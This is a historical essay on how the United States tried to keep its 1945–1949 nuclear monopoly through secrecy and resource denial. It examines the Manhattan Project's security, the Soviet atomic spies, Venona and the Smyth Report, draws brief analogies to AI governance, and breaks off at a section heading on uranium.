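# Keeping a technology monopoly by nuclear threats or by preventing espionage: the record since 1941 and its bearing on AI

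## What a nuclear monopoly is, and two ways of keeping one

A nuclear monopoly is a period in which only one state has nuclear weapons. The only such period so far lasted four years and six weeks, from 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded its first test device at Alamogordo, New Mexico, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The Soviet test came twenty months after the Soviet government's target but several years before the CIA had thought one probable, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

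The United States had two main ways to try to prolong its nuclear monopoly. It could threaten or attack the Soviet programme, or it could deny the Soviet Union the knowledge and materials needed to build a bomb. Holloway notes that President Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against Moscow. His government relied on secrecy and control of uranium. Later governments have used both methods against other countries' nuclear programmes. The same two options now come up in arguments about advanced AI, where a leader can guard its models and chips or threaten a rival's data centres.

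A third option was to give up the monopoly on agreed terms. In March 1946 a board of consultants to the State Department proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and every plant capable of making bomb material (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*). The board assumed that the American monopoly could not be permanent, and expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Negotiations at the United Nations failed, which left the two options the United States could pursue alone.

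Political scientists also use "monopoly" in a looser sense. Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, applies "nuclear monopoly" to any two opponents when only one has nuclear weapons, so the United States had one over Iraq in 1990. Only from 1945 to 1949 did the United States have a monopoly over every other country, and even then Britain and Canada shared some of the theory, know-how and access to ore.

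### What a bomb programme needs

A country that wants a usable bomb needs knowledge, fissile material, an industry to produce that material, and a means of delivery.

Knowledge was the least exclusive of the four. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, warned the government that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940. They thought those physicists could retrace the American path within a few years, whatever anyone did to hide it (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). Practical skill was scarcer. Engineers and metallurgists had learned a great deal by building and running the plants, and much of that was tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and documents do not fully convey.

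Fissile material means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, either of which can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Both are made from uranium ore. Barnard and colleagues called uranium indispensable because no other reasonably abundant natural substance can keep a chain reaction going. Thorium is slightly more common, but it is useful only to someone who already has a fair amount of uranium.

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which is unsuitable for a bomb. One way to get bomb material is to separate out the rare uranium-235, which is chemically the same and only slightly lighter. The other is to put uranium in a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically.

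The Manhattan Project did both and ended up with two designs. Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, was a gun-type weapon. It fired one piece of enriched uranium into another, so that two pieces too small to explode separately formed a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, was an implosion weapon, in which conventional explosives squeezed a plutonium core inward. Compressed material goes critical in smaller amounts, so implosion needs less of a scarce metal, but it is much harder to engineer. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed both bombs, was confident enough in the gun type to let it be used in war without a full-scale test, according to the National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons*. The device tested at Alamogordo used plutonium. Plutonium does not work in a gun-type bomb, so a country that can make only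 plutonium has to master implosion, which later mattered a good deal for the Soviet Union.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on making enriched uranium and plutonium. The site-by-site accounts in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* total $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, cost $390 million. Los Alamos cost $74 million. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, estimates that about 80 per cent of the money went on plants for fissile material and 4 per cent on Los Alamos. Nearly three quarters of the total was spent on plant rather than operating expenses, so the United States had paid for a production system that could keep making bombs.

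Wellerstein uses these figures to explain why wartime Germany was nowhere near a bomb. German physicists had some things wrong, but the main trouble was that Germany never got as far as an industrial programme. Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." In 1993, fissile material was still "the greatest single obstacle" for most countries that might want nuclear weapons, according to *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

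The Manhattan Project cost more because no one knew in advance what would work. Oak Ridge pursued three enrichment technologies in parallel, as the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes, and the project spent another $27 million on heavy-water plants in case the Hanford reactors failed. A rival who knew the results could skip such backups. Barnard and colleagues thought a leak of theory would help a rival in roughly this way, by ruling out dead ends, settling some design choices early, and letting the rival work on several stages at once.

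Delivery added little to the project's cost because the bombers already existed. Brookings puts the cost of modifying 46 B-29s, with crew training and support, at $76 million, against $21.6 billion for the rest of the project, both in 1996 dollars. On Wellerstein's rough figures, the whole B-29 production run cost about $2.5 billion in wartime dollars, more than the atomic project itself. Franck and colleagues worried about an enemy who would need no bombers because he had hidden his weapons in American cities beforehand.

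The two routes get a grip on these requirements at different points.

| Requirement | Keeping it from a rival | Threatening or attacking it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Secrecy, limits on publication, counterintelligence (finding and stopping foreign spies) | Little to hit except the scientists themselves |
| Fissile material | Buying up ore, controlling exports of nuclear material | Demands to halt production or surrender stocks |
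| Industry | Withholding plant designs and specialised equipment | Strikes on large, fixed plants |
| Delivery | Controls on missile and aircraft technology | Strikes on airfields and launch sites, very late in the day |

### Coercion, prevention and denial

Coercion means using threats of force, or limited force, to make another state stop or give up something. A deterrent threat is meant to keep a state from starting something. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman sent B-29s to Europe to signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary, although the aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. A compellent threat is meant to make a state change what it is already doing, as when the Eisenhower administration hinted in 1953 that it would use nuclear weapons unless the Korean War ended. Holloway thinks Stalin's death that March did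 more to end the war than the hints did.

Compellence is probably harder than deterrence, and an American threat against the Soviet bomb would have had to compel Stalin to stop a project he had already begun. He signed the decree that set up a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

A preventive war or strike is an attack on a rival that is not about to attack, meant to keep it from growing stronger. An American raid in 1947 on the Soviet plutonium works, where the first production reactor was still under construction, would have been a preventive strike. The other way to preserve a monopoly is denial, which means keeping knowledge, materials, equipment or skilled people from a rival. The Western Allies practised denial when they set out to corner the world supply of high-quality uranium ore.

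A nuclear monopoly has given less leverage than some theorists expected. Avey quotes Robert Pape, a political scientist, as saying that coercion is virtually assured of success when nuclear capabilities are completely one-sided. But the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in the third year of the American monopoly and kept the blockade up for nearly a year. Avey also cites a count of sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, against nineteen between states that had no nuclear weapons. These totals are a crude guide, since the states with nuclear weapons are mostly large or embattled and would fight more than average anyway. They do show that being the only side with nuclear weapons does not always make other states comply.

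Avey argues that using a nuclear weapon has drawbacks even for a state that faces no nuclear reply. It may destroy what is in dispute, harm friends and neutrals, widen the war or push other countries to build bombs. A non-nuclear opponent can therefore act with some freedom, provided it never threatens the nuclear state so seriously that using the weapon seems worthwhile despite those drawbacks. More powerful opponents have to be more careful.

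This reasoning can both weaken and strengthen a threat to attack a rival's weapons programme. The programme is slow and kills nobody while it is under way, so no single month of it seems worth a nuclear war. But the finished weapon is about the largest danger a rival can pose, so the threat to use force should become more believable as the programme nears completion. By then the attacker needs to know how near completion it is.

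### Why each route needs the other

Any threat against a programme depends on knowing that it exists, where its plants are and how far along they are. The CIA misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, so a president who planned to act at the last safe moment would have missed it by years. Better technology did not solve the problem. Western intelligence failed to detect one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium until after the Gulf War of 1991, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a large part of the Iraqi programme had escaped notice, even though the production of nuclear material gives off more signs than any other stage. Barnard and colleagues had recognised in 1946 that inspectors cannot search sensibly for a factory that runs on a principle they have never heard of.

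Secrecy also needs a penalty. Franck and colleagues' report argued that secrecy would fail within a few years. Its first page carries a stamp invoking the Espionage Act, which made it a crime to show the contents to an unauthorised person, and officials later permanently inked out some of its sentences. The threat of prosecution can deter a physicist in Chicago, but an American court can't punish the foreign government that receives his papers. Punishing that government requires some form of coercion.

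Denying a rival materials can also fail if information leaks. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the atomic spies and their lessons for AI, shows how this happened with the Soviet bomb. Allied purchases left the Soviet Union with low-quality uranium ore, from which separating enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slow and expensive. The same ore was good enough for making plutonium. A plutonium bomb required the more difficult implosion design, but Soviet spies had supplied that design.

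The two routes can also conflict. To threaten anyone with a new weapon, a state must reveal that the weapon works, which may be its most valuable secret. Franck and colleagues used this as an argument against bombing Japan. They reasoned that if an arms race was coming regardless, the United States should want its rivals to start late and put in less effort, without knowing that a bomb would work, while it used the extra time to build a large stockpile. Stalin's decree two weeks after Hiroshima fits their reasoning, though the Soviet Union already had a small project and might well have expanded it anyway.

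### Feasibility, stability and the price of a year

A way of keeping a monopoly has to pass two tests. The first is feasibility, meaning that the leading state could have carried it out with the forces, information and political support it had at the time. A raid that needed more bombs than existed fails this test even if the strategy was sound, and so does a security system that would have removed half the project's physicists.

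Stability means that the monopoly, once protected, lasts without repeated war or ever-growing effort. Cornering uranium was feasible in 1945 because Western countries controlled the largest known deposits. Franck and colleagues doubted that this control could last, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land surface and probably had large reserves of its own. Bombing a reactor raises a similar problem if the people who built it survive and want to build another.

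Both ways of keeping a monopoly can be compared by how many years they delay a rival, and by the money spent, the lives lost and the effect on the rival's determination. The delay is the time between when the rival would have got the bomb without interference and when it did get it. The first date has to be estimated, and most disagreements about whether a policy worked are about that estimate. On the rival's determination, Holloway finds that the American bomb made Stalin more cautious but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking as if he could be intimidated.

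The covering letter to Barnard and colleagues' report contains an early estimate of how long secrecy could delay another country's bomb. Its signatories thought that if the United States disclosed the facts foreign delegates needed to judge the plan for international control, a country able to build a bomb in five years might save as much as one year. The disclosure would make no appreciable difference to a slower programme. The board was less sure, and thought that even a full disclosure of theory might save no significant time or might save a year or so.

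The signers were promoting a plan, which gave them a reason to keep the figure low. But General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project and cared more about its secrets than almost anyone, also signed the letter. The estimate covers theory but not know-how or bomb design, so it probably understates the value of a thorough leak.

Franck and colleagues guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the whole American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The first guess was very close. They thought the United States could use that time to scatter its industry and the population of its big cities so widely that a surprise attack would not be worthwhile.

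## Secrecy and Soviet spying in the Manhattan Project, 1941 to 1945

When Franck and colleagues warned in June 1945 that secrecy would fail within a few years, Soviet intelligence already had papers from inside Los Alamos. Moscow had probably known of the plans for a bomb since September 1941, through John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who received the government's atomic reports. That was almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. The physicists' own censorship also helped to reveal the project. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history, describes how Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American work on fission had suddenly stopped appearing in print and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him. The army could still hope to protect only the details of how to make a bomb.

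### How the army guarded the project

The Manhattan Project protected its secrets mainly by compartmentalizing information. Under the rules set out in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, workers received only the information their jobs required. Managers divided plant blueprints so that no single holder could work out the whole design, and told manufacturers to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another. Officials gave workers at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of the process they were running. When the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories needed to share results, General Groves and the two laboratory heads listed by name the people who could talk to each other, and barred them from discussing production reactors, weapons and timetables.

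Information was shared more freely inside Los Alamos. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein describes a memo of June 1943 in which Oppenheimer sought a compromise between the free exchange most of his scientists wanted and the strict need-to-know rule Groves preferred. This probably helped the work on the bomb, but it also meant that a spy could learn a lot from his colleagues in the one laboratory where the weapon designs came together.

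Security officers checked employees' backgrounds and looked more closely at people who had recently come from abroad. Because trained scientists were scarce, project leaders decided doubtful cases one by one, weighing the risk each person posed against what he could contribute. Groves later wrote that speed had been the overriding consideration.

In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of other materials. Censors checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for such references. The request was voluntary, and a few references still got into print. Late that year several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft office about secret work at Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war, and officials had the story withdrawn.

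The army and the FBI coordinated their counterintelligence work poorly. An agreement between the agencies made army intelligence responsible for catching spies in the military establishment and much of the munitions industry, including the bomb project. Groves then built his own counterintelligence corps, with eleven branch offices and agents who posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. The army did not tell the FBI what it was guarding. The FBI took a couple of years to work out that the Manhattan Project existed, according to the historian John Earl Haynes in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*. In 1944 both agencies were following Martin Kamen, a Berkeley chemist, and neither knew that the other was doing so. Their teams met in the doorway of the San Francisco restaurant where he was having lunch with a Soviet intelligence officer.

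Secrecy slowed the work, though nobody knows by how much. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that without compartmentalization the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month because he found the rules unworkable. Groves, however, thought compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them at their own jobs. Szilard was the policy's angriest critic, so his figure should be discounted somewhat, but Franck, who thought the army had been right to be strict, also spoke of wasted talent and lost time.

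### Axis spies, loose talk and Congress

During the war, the project's security staff handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, about 200 of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) quotes these counts from the project's official history. Most of the leaks resulted from carelessness or ignorance.

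Wellerstein argues that the secrecy system was meant to keep out the Axis, to keep out wartime allies such as the Soviet Union, and, at home, to stop scientists from seeing the whole project and politicians and the public from learning that it existed. He thinks the army succeeded against the Axis and at home but failed against the Soviet Union. Groves had particular reason to worry about Congress. Wellerstein points out that a congressional vote could have stopped the project, while German knowledge of it probably couldn't have. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, threatened to fight the project's budget and go public with his concerns unless the War Department told him what the money was for. He had heard that a barrel of what the project was making would keep Berlin burning for a year. The Secretary of War put him off until May, when Engel and four colleagues toured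 Oak Ridge.

Groves's testimony supports Wellerstein. After the war he told Congress that his security apparatus was mainly meant to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to root out disloyalty. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the bomb programme for Congress, makes the same point more sympathetically. It argues that because even the project's existence was secret, the guards had to watch everyone, down to the typists, and could not concentrate on the few people whose knowledge would help Moscow most. Haynes ranks the Soviet Union fourth among the targets of American counterintelligence, behind Germany, Japan and Italy.

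Investigators did pursue Soviet agents. In 1943 the FBI learned that a Soviet officer named Zubilin had given Steve Nelson, a Communist Party official, money to infiltrate a Berkeley laboratory that worked for the project, and it passed the lead to the War Department. A microphone in Nelson's house picked up Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist, offering his help, and Weinberg lost his place on the project. In 1944 investigators saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, meeting Arthur Adams of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. The army called Hiskey up from the reserves and posted him to the Canadian north.

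In each of these cases the scientist, or someone close to him, had met a person the FBI was already watching. The spies at Los Alamos handed their papers to American couriers, so watching known suspects did not expose them. Yet the project's internal history, written in 1944, credited prompt investigation with preventing any substantial loss of information, because security officials were judging their success by the spies they had caught. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reported this claim after officials declassified the page containing it.

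### Six spies

**Klaus Fuchs** did the most damage. He was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain when Hitler came to power, joined the British atomic work in 1941 and offered himself to Soviet intelligence the same year. He came to America with the British scientific mission, and at Columbia University in 1944 he was one of three Britons with full access to the work on gaseous diffusion, which became the main American method of enriching uranium. In August 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The army had thus let him work on both uranium enrichment and bomb design, the most important separation in the project's security system. For political reasons, he gave the Soviets quantitative data about both the diffusion process and the bomb. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy noted that he was known for scrupulously obeying the security rules.

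**Theodore Hall** was a Harvard physics graduate and communist who was nineteen when he worked on the plutonium bomb. On leave in New York in the autumn of 1944, he found a Soviet contact with some difficulty, and that December he delivered an account of the bomb's progress that was probably the first secret to reach Moscow from Los Alamos. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* quotes the explanation he gave half a century later: "It seemed to me that an American monopoly was dangerous and should be prevented." His case should worry anyone who plans to keep a monopoly by secrecy, because he spied out of fear of the monopoly, and a government can't remove that motive without giving the monopoly up.

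**David Greenglass**, an army machinist at Los Alamos, worked on moulds for the explosive lenses, the charges shaped to squeeze an implosion bomb's core evenly. He had joined the Young Communist League at sixteen. His wife Ruth recruited him at the request of his sister and brother-in-law, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg. He supplied sketches of the lens work and a diagram of the whole bomb, but could not provide the mathematics of the lenses when a Soviet officer asked for it. He took $850 in all, and is the only one of the six for whom money may have mattered much.

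**Allan Nunn May**, a British physicist and secret communist, worked on the Canadian side of the project and visited the Chicago laboratory three times in 1944. Soviet officers in Ottawa, who already knew his politics, approached him. He wrote them a general report on atomic energy and gave them small samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233. He told investigators that most of his report was about to be published. The Joint Committee's staff did not believe him, because he had seen much that was still secret six years later.

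**George Koval** was the only trained agent of the six. He was born in America to communist parents, who took him to the Soviet Union in the 1930s. After he earned an engineering degree in Moscow, the GRU recruited him and sent him back to America under his own name. The army drafted him, noticed his test scores, and by chance assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge and then at a plant in Ohio. His information was mostly about plutonium production and polonium initiators, the small neutron sources that start a bomb's chain reaction, according to Klehr and Haynes (2023), in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

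**Oscar Seborer**, an engineer at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, belonged to a communist family network, and Soviet intelligence gave him the code name Godsend. An associate told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula" for the bomb. The historians Klehr and Haynes identified him publicly in 2019 but were still waiting for files that would show what his work had been, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*.

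Other Soviet sources included Russell McNutt, a civil engineer who supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge. OSTI lists several more known only by code names, including a physicist who moved to Hanford in October 1943.

### Ten thousand pages, and a tenth of one per cent

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that about 10,000 pages of technical material reached the Soviet Union and that Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees.

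The page count comes from *Spies*, a 2009 book by Haynes, Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer who had copied out notes from the KGB's archive. Other evidence makes it believable. Klehr and Haynes cite Soviet documents in which Adams sent Moscow about 1,000 pages on film and then another 3,869 pages in the summer of 1944. Adams alone would then account for nearly half the total, if the total includes GRU material at all. But the number of pages is a poor measure of harm. Adams's best-known source was a chemist in Chicago, and a few pages from Fuchs on implosion were surely worth more to a bomb designer than a large volume of material on chemistry.

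The essay gives no source for its figure of 0.1 per cent. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the wartime workforce in all three countries at about 200,000, so 0.1 per cent would be 200 people. About a dozen spies are known, including those identified only by code name, which is under 0.01 per cent of the workforce. The essay's figure is therefore correct as an upper limit, but more than ten times the known share.

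The figure of one spy in ten thousand also uses the wrong denominator. The committee's staff thought only a few hundred people knew enough to give Moscow information of sweeping importance, and they counted Fuchs, Nunn May and Greenglass among them. If there were three hundred such people, the three spies made up one per cent of them. A security officer would despair of finding one spy among ten thousand people, but he could search a list of three hundred names he already had.

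### Why Moscow wanted the design twice

Both Fuchs and Hall described the implosion bomb. This mattered because a single source might have exaggerated what he knew, or the FBI might have been feeding him false drawings. A subtly wrong design would have set the Soviet project back months and wasted a load of scarce plutonium. The people in charge also had reason to believe they would be executed if the first test failed, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes, drawing on Holloway and the historian Michael Gordin.

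Fuchs and Hall spied independently, so agreement between their reports was good evidence that the information was genuine. Fuchs had volunteered in Britain in 1941. Hall volunteered in New York in 1944 and used his college roommate as a courier. Neither knew the other was spying. To plant a false design, the FBI would have had to control both men and keep their stories consistent. Greenglass gave a third, less complete account from the machine shop, where he had handled the parts.

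Catching only some of the spies would have been more useful than it seems. If security officers had caught Hall and Greenglass but not Fuchs, the Soviets would still have had the design, but from only one source, and their scientists would have had to do more checking before copying it.

### Venona came too late

The Army's codebreakers began working on Soviet cables in 1943, in a project they called Venona. Soviet clerks enciphered messages with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if nobody uses the same sheet twice. Some sheets had been used twice, which let analysts compare pairs of messages and work out parts of both. According to the Nuclear Museum, Meredith Gardner made the first breaks into the messages in 1946. By then a year had passed since the Alamogordo test, and the Los Alamos spies had left or were leaving.

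| Spy | Access to the wartime project ended | When and how investigators found out |
|---|---|---|
| Nunn May | September 1945 | Late 1945, from papers that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, took when he defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa |
| Greenglass | March 1946 | 1950, from the confession of his courier, Harry Gold |
| Fuchs | June 1946 | 1949, from Venona; he confessed in January 1950 |
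| Hall | By autumn 1946 | About 1950, from Venona; he admitted nothing until the 1990s |
| Koval | 1946 | Years later, after he had returned to Moscow |
| Seborer | 1946 | After he defected to the Soviet bloc in 1951 |

The cables used code names, which the FBI had to match to people by their movements. Few senior scientists had worked first at Columbia and then at Los Alamos, which led the FBI to Fuchs. His confession led to Gold. The KGB was short of couriers and had once sent Gold to see both Fuchs and Greenglass on a single trip, so Gold led the FBI to Greenglass. Greenglass then led it to the Rosenbergs. Hall had used other couriers, so this trail did not lead to him. When the FBI questioned him, he refused to confess, and the government would not reveal in court that it was reading Soviet cables, so he went free.

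Venona stopped some losses, since Fuchs had gone on to pass secrets from the British weapons programme, but it came too late to protect the wartime secrets. In April 1951, the Joint Committee's staff listed the people definitely known to have passed atomic information while they worked on the project. The list included Fuchs, Nunn May and Greenglass, but not Hall, Koval or Seborer.

### What it would have taken to stop them

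OSTI's history concludes that Soviet spies could hardly have been kept out of the project, because so many Americans sympathised with communism and the Soviet network was already so large. That is probably right about the project as a whole, which had dozens of sites and hired tens of thousands of people in a hurry, but it is too pessimistic about the handful of spies at Los Alamos.

Fuchs was the hardest spy to stop. The British government had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports called him a communist, but it had no way to check, and an accusation from the Gestapo against a refugee from Hitler was easy to discount. Britain vouched for him in writing, and the Americans accepted this without asking what it was based on, because Britain was a sovereign ally. Vetting him themselves would have reopened a quarrel that had just taken many months to settle, in which the British had accused the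 Americans of using security as an excuse to withhold information. His past would also have been hard to check, because he had spent most of his early life in what was now enemy territory.

The evidence on Greenglass and Hall was in the United States. Greenglass had belonged to the Young Communist League, and Hall had joined a Marxist club at Harvard. A closer check on the few hundred people with important knowledge might well have turned up both facts, but it would have needed the FBI's files and agents, and the army had excluded the FBI from clearing the project's staff. Tighter control of leave would also have helped, since Hall made contact during a trip home and Greenglass met his courier in an Albuquerque flat on a weekend pass. Agents began searching train passengers near Los Alamos only after Hiroshima, and one of Hall's couriers, Lona Cohen, got past them with his papers hidden in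 a box of tissues.

To deter spies, the army would also have had to punish somebody. Hiskey's luggage held seven pages of notes outlining the project, but the army removed him in 1944 without charges because a trial would have drawn attention to the bomb. It did not want Adams prosecuted or allowed to leave the country, and he slipped away in 1946. No court would have accepted the FBI's best evidence against him, which came from an illegal break-in. As a result, no one at Los Alamos saw a colleague go to prison for spying in time to be deterred by it.

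Even a well-run security system would have had a large gap, because neither Britain nor the United States had an agent in Moscow during the war who could report what the Soviet services were receiving. A defector exposed Nunn May, and codebreakers exposed Fuchs. The army could not have planned for either the defection or the codebreaking in 1944.

### Talent and loyalty

Defenders of the project's leniency usually argue that it would have lost irreplaceable people under a strict rule against communist ties. This is true of the project's leadership. Oppenheimer had given money to communist causes for years, and his wife and brother were former party members. In June 1943 an army investigator reported that he might still be connected with the party and suggested replacing him or at least training a successor. Groves had him cleared the next month as "absolutely essential". Soviet intelligence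 tried to recruit him from 1941 to 1945 and failed. A blanket ban would have removed him as head of Los Alamos, and no one has found a leak that his removal would have stopped.

Excluding suspected communists could also have kept out people who weren't communists. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, later head of the Chicago laboratory, because he had signed some petitions. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, overruled it. In a passage Wellerstein quotes, Bush reasoned that physicists already knew enough to give secrets away, so it was safer to bring the doubtful ones in, swear them to secrecy and watch them than to leave them out. Exclusion can also help a rival directly. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

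The defence is much weaker for junior staff. Greenglass was a machinist who had dropped out of engineering school, Koval was a drafted technician, and Hall was gifted but still a teenager. The army could have replaced any of them in weeks. It removed Hiskey, Weinberg and several other Berkeley and Chicago employees in the middle of the war, and none of the histories records that this caused a delay.

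Fuchs was neither clearly irreplaceable nor easily replaced. American scientists agreed almost unanimously that British and Canadian help had brought the bomb materially closer, but they were speaking of the missions as a whole, not of one theorist. Los Alamos could probably have managed without him, but it would have had to single him out from all the refugees and former leftists on its staff. A rule that made exceptions for irreplaceable people and was strict with everyone else would quite possibly have kept out Hall, Greenglass and Koval but still let Fuchs in.

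## How much longer better secrecy would have kept the monopoly, 1945 to 1952

Even if the army had kept out every spy, the Soviet Union would still have built a bomb. David Holloway, who wrote the first full history of the Soviet project, thinks the Soviet Union could have had one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American bomb. The American monopoly would then have lasted six or seven years instead of four. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the stolen papers saved much time.

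### Holloway's estimate and Gordin's doubts

Holloway bases his estimate on how good Soviet physics already was. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, he describes a 1941 calculation by Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton that put the critical mass of a bomb at ten kilograms. They did this without espionage, working from a journal article by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain. Peierls used the same article in the memorandum that started the British project. The German invasion stopped the Soviet work before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish.

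Soviet designers also did well later without much American help. Fuchs passed on the early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but they did not work, and the hydrogen bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 was an original design, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb with half the weight and twice the force of the Nagasaki bomb, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. Designers who could improve on the American bomb by 1951 could probably have produced a first bomb of their own at about that time, although they had learned a lot from copying the American one.

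The stolen papers did help. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wrote that they let him "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", as quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). That summary of Holloway's book gives only a vague estimate of the time saved, "months or even years". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* takes Holloway's estimate to be two to three years, and calls it a subjective guess but a plausible one.

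Gordin (2010) explains why the Soviets were slow to use the papers. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected disinformation. He set up parallel laboratories to check every item two or three times, and kept a separate team of German scientists in reserve. The papers were in English, incomplete and often out of date, and none gave a scale, so engineers could not tell from them how big a factory had to be. Only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read them, so Kurchatov had to pass on what he learned to his colleagues as suggestions in seminars. In his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin leaves open whether the Soviets saved any time, but says they "surely saved much uncertainty".

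Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues, and Gordin partly concedes the point. In his 2010 talk he said that the Soviets would probably have built the bomb "in not much longer" without spies, which implies that spying saved them some time.

According to The New York Review of Books, the first Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946 and the first production reactor in June 1948. The bomb test came fourteen months later. The Soviets could not test a bomb without plutonium, so a stolen design saved time only if their own designers would otherwise have finished after the plutonium was ready.

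The most valuable thing Fuchs and Hall reported was that plutonium will not work in a gun-type bomb. Its atoms split spontaneously so often that the chain reaction starts before the gun has brought the two pieces of plutonium together. Without the spies, Soviet physicists would probably have discovered this only when they had reactor-made plutonium to measure, in 1947 at the earliest, and would have begun serious work on implosion after that. They would have known what to look for, because Georgii Flerov had helped to discover spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940. This suggests that better secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by one or two years rather than three, near the lower end of Holloway's range.

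| Case | First Soviet test | Length of the American monopoly | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 29 August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | None |
| Spying saved one year | August 1950 | 5 years 1 month | 1 year |
| Start of Holloway's range | January 1951 | 5 years 5 months | 1 year 4 months |
| End of Holloway's range | December 1952 | 7 years 2 months, because Britain tested first, in October 1952 | 3 years 1 month |

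By Holloway's dates, spying shortened the American monopoly by between a quarter and a little over two fifths. But this compares the actual monopoly with one in which there was no spying at all. Realistic security rules would probably have missed Fuchs, so they would have extended the monopoly only by the extra time Moscow would have needed to check a single source's account, probably months rather than years.

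### The Smyth Report

Within a week of Hiroshima, the US government published its own history of the Manhattan Project, written by Henry DeWolf Smyth, chairman of the physics department at Princeton. The Smyth Report included only what a well-equipped laboratory could have worked out for itself within one or two years.

Groves had practical reasons for releasing so much. Reporters were investigating the project, and tens of thousands of former employees had stories to tell. A single official account showed them all what they could and could not discuss. Groves also feared that uncontrolled leaks would "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". Officials expected the Soviets to learn most of the account's contents soon anyway.

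Critics thought the Smyth report gave away too much. Szilard said it "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Groves believed the valuable secrets were the most technical ones, which Smyth had omitted, but his critics believed that knowing the general outline of a programme that had worked would save a rival more time.

Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Soviet officials translated the report and distributed it widely, and thousands of engineers and workers who never saw stolen documents learned the basics of their new industry from it. It gave managers a checklist of the problems in separating isotopes, and they could guess from its omissions which methods had failed. Spies then supplied some of the missing information, notably about implosion.

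Nobody has put a reliable figure on how much time the Smyth report saved the Soviet project. In *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Gordin's book, the historian Barton Bernstein considers the question still open because so much of the Soviet project remains secret. The rule for what Smyth could include suggests that any single fact saved at most a year or two, and Soviet laboratories could have worked on many facts at once. Holloway presumably took the report's publication as given when he estimated the value of spying. A government that had stopped the spies and also published nothing might therefore have gained somewhat more time than he allows, if it could have kept all those former employees quiet.

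### Cornering the world's uranium

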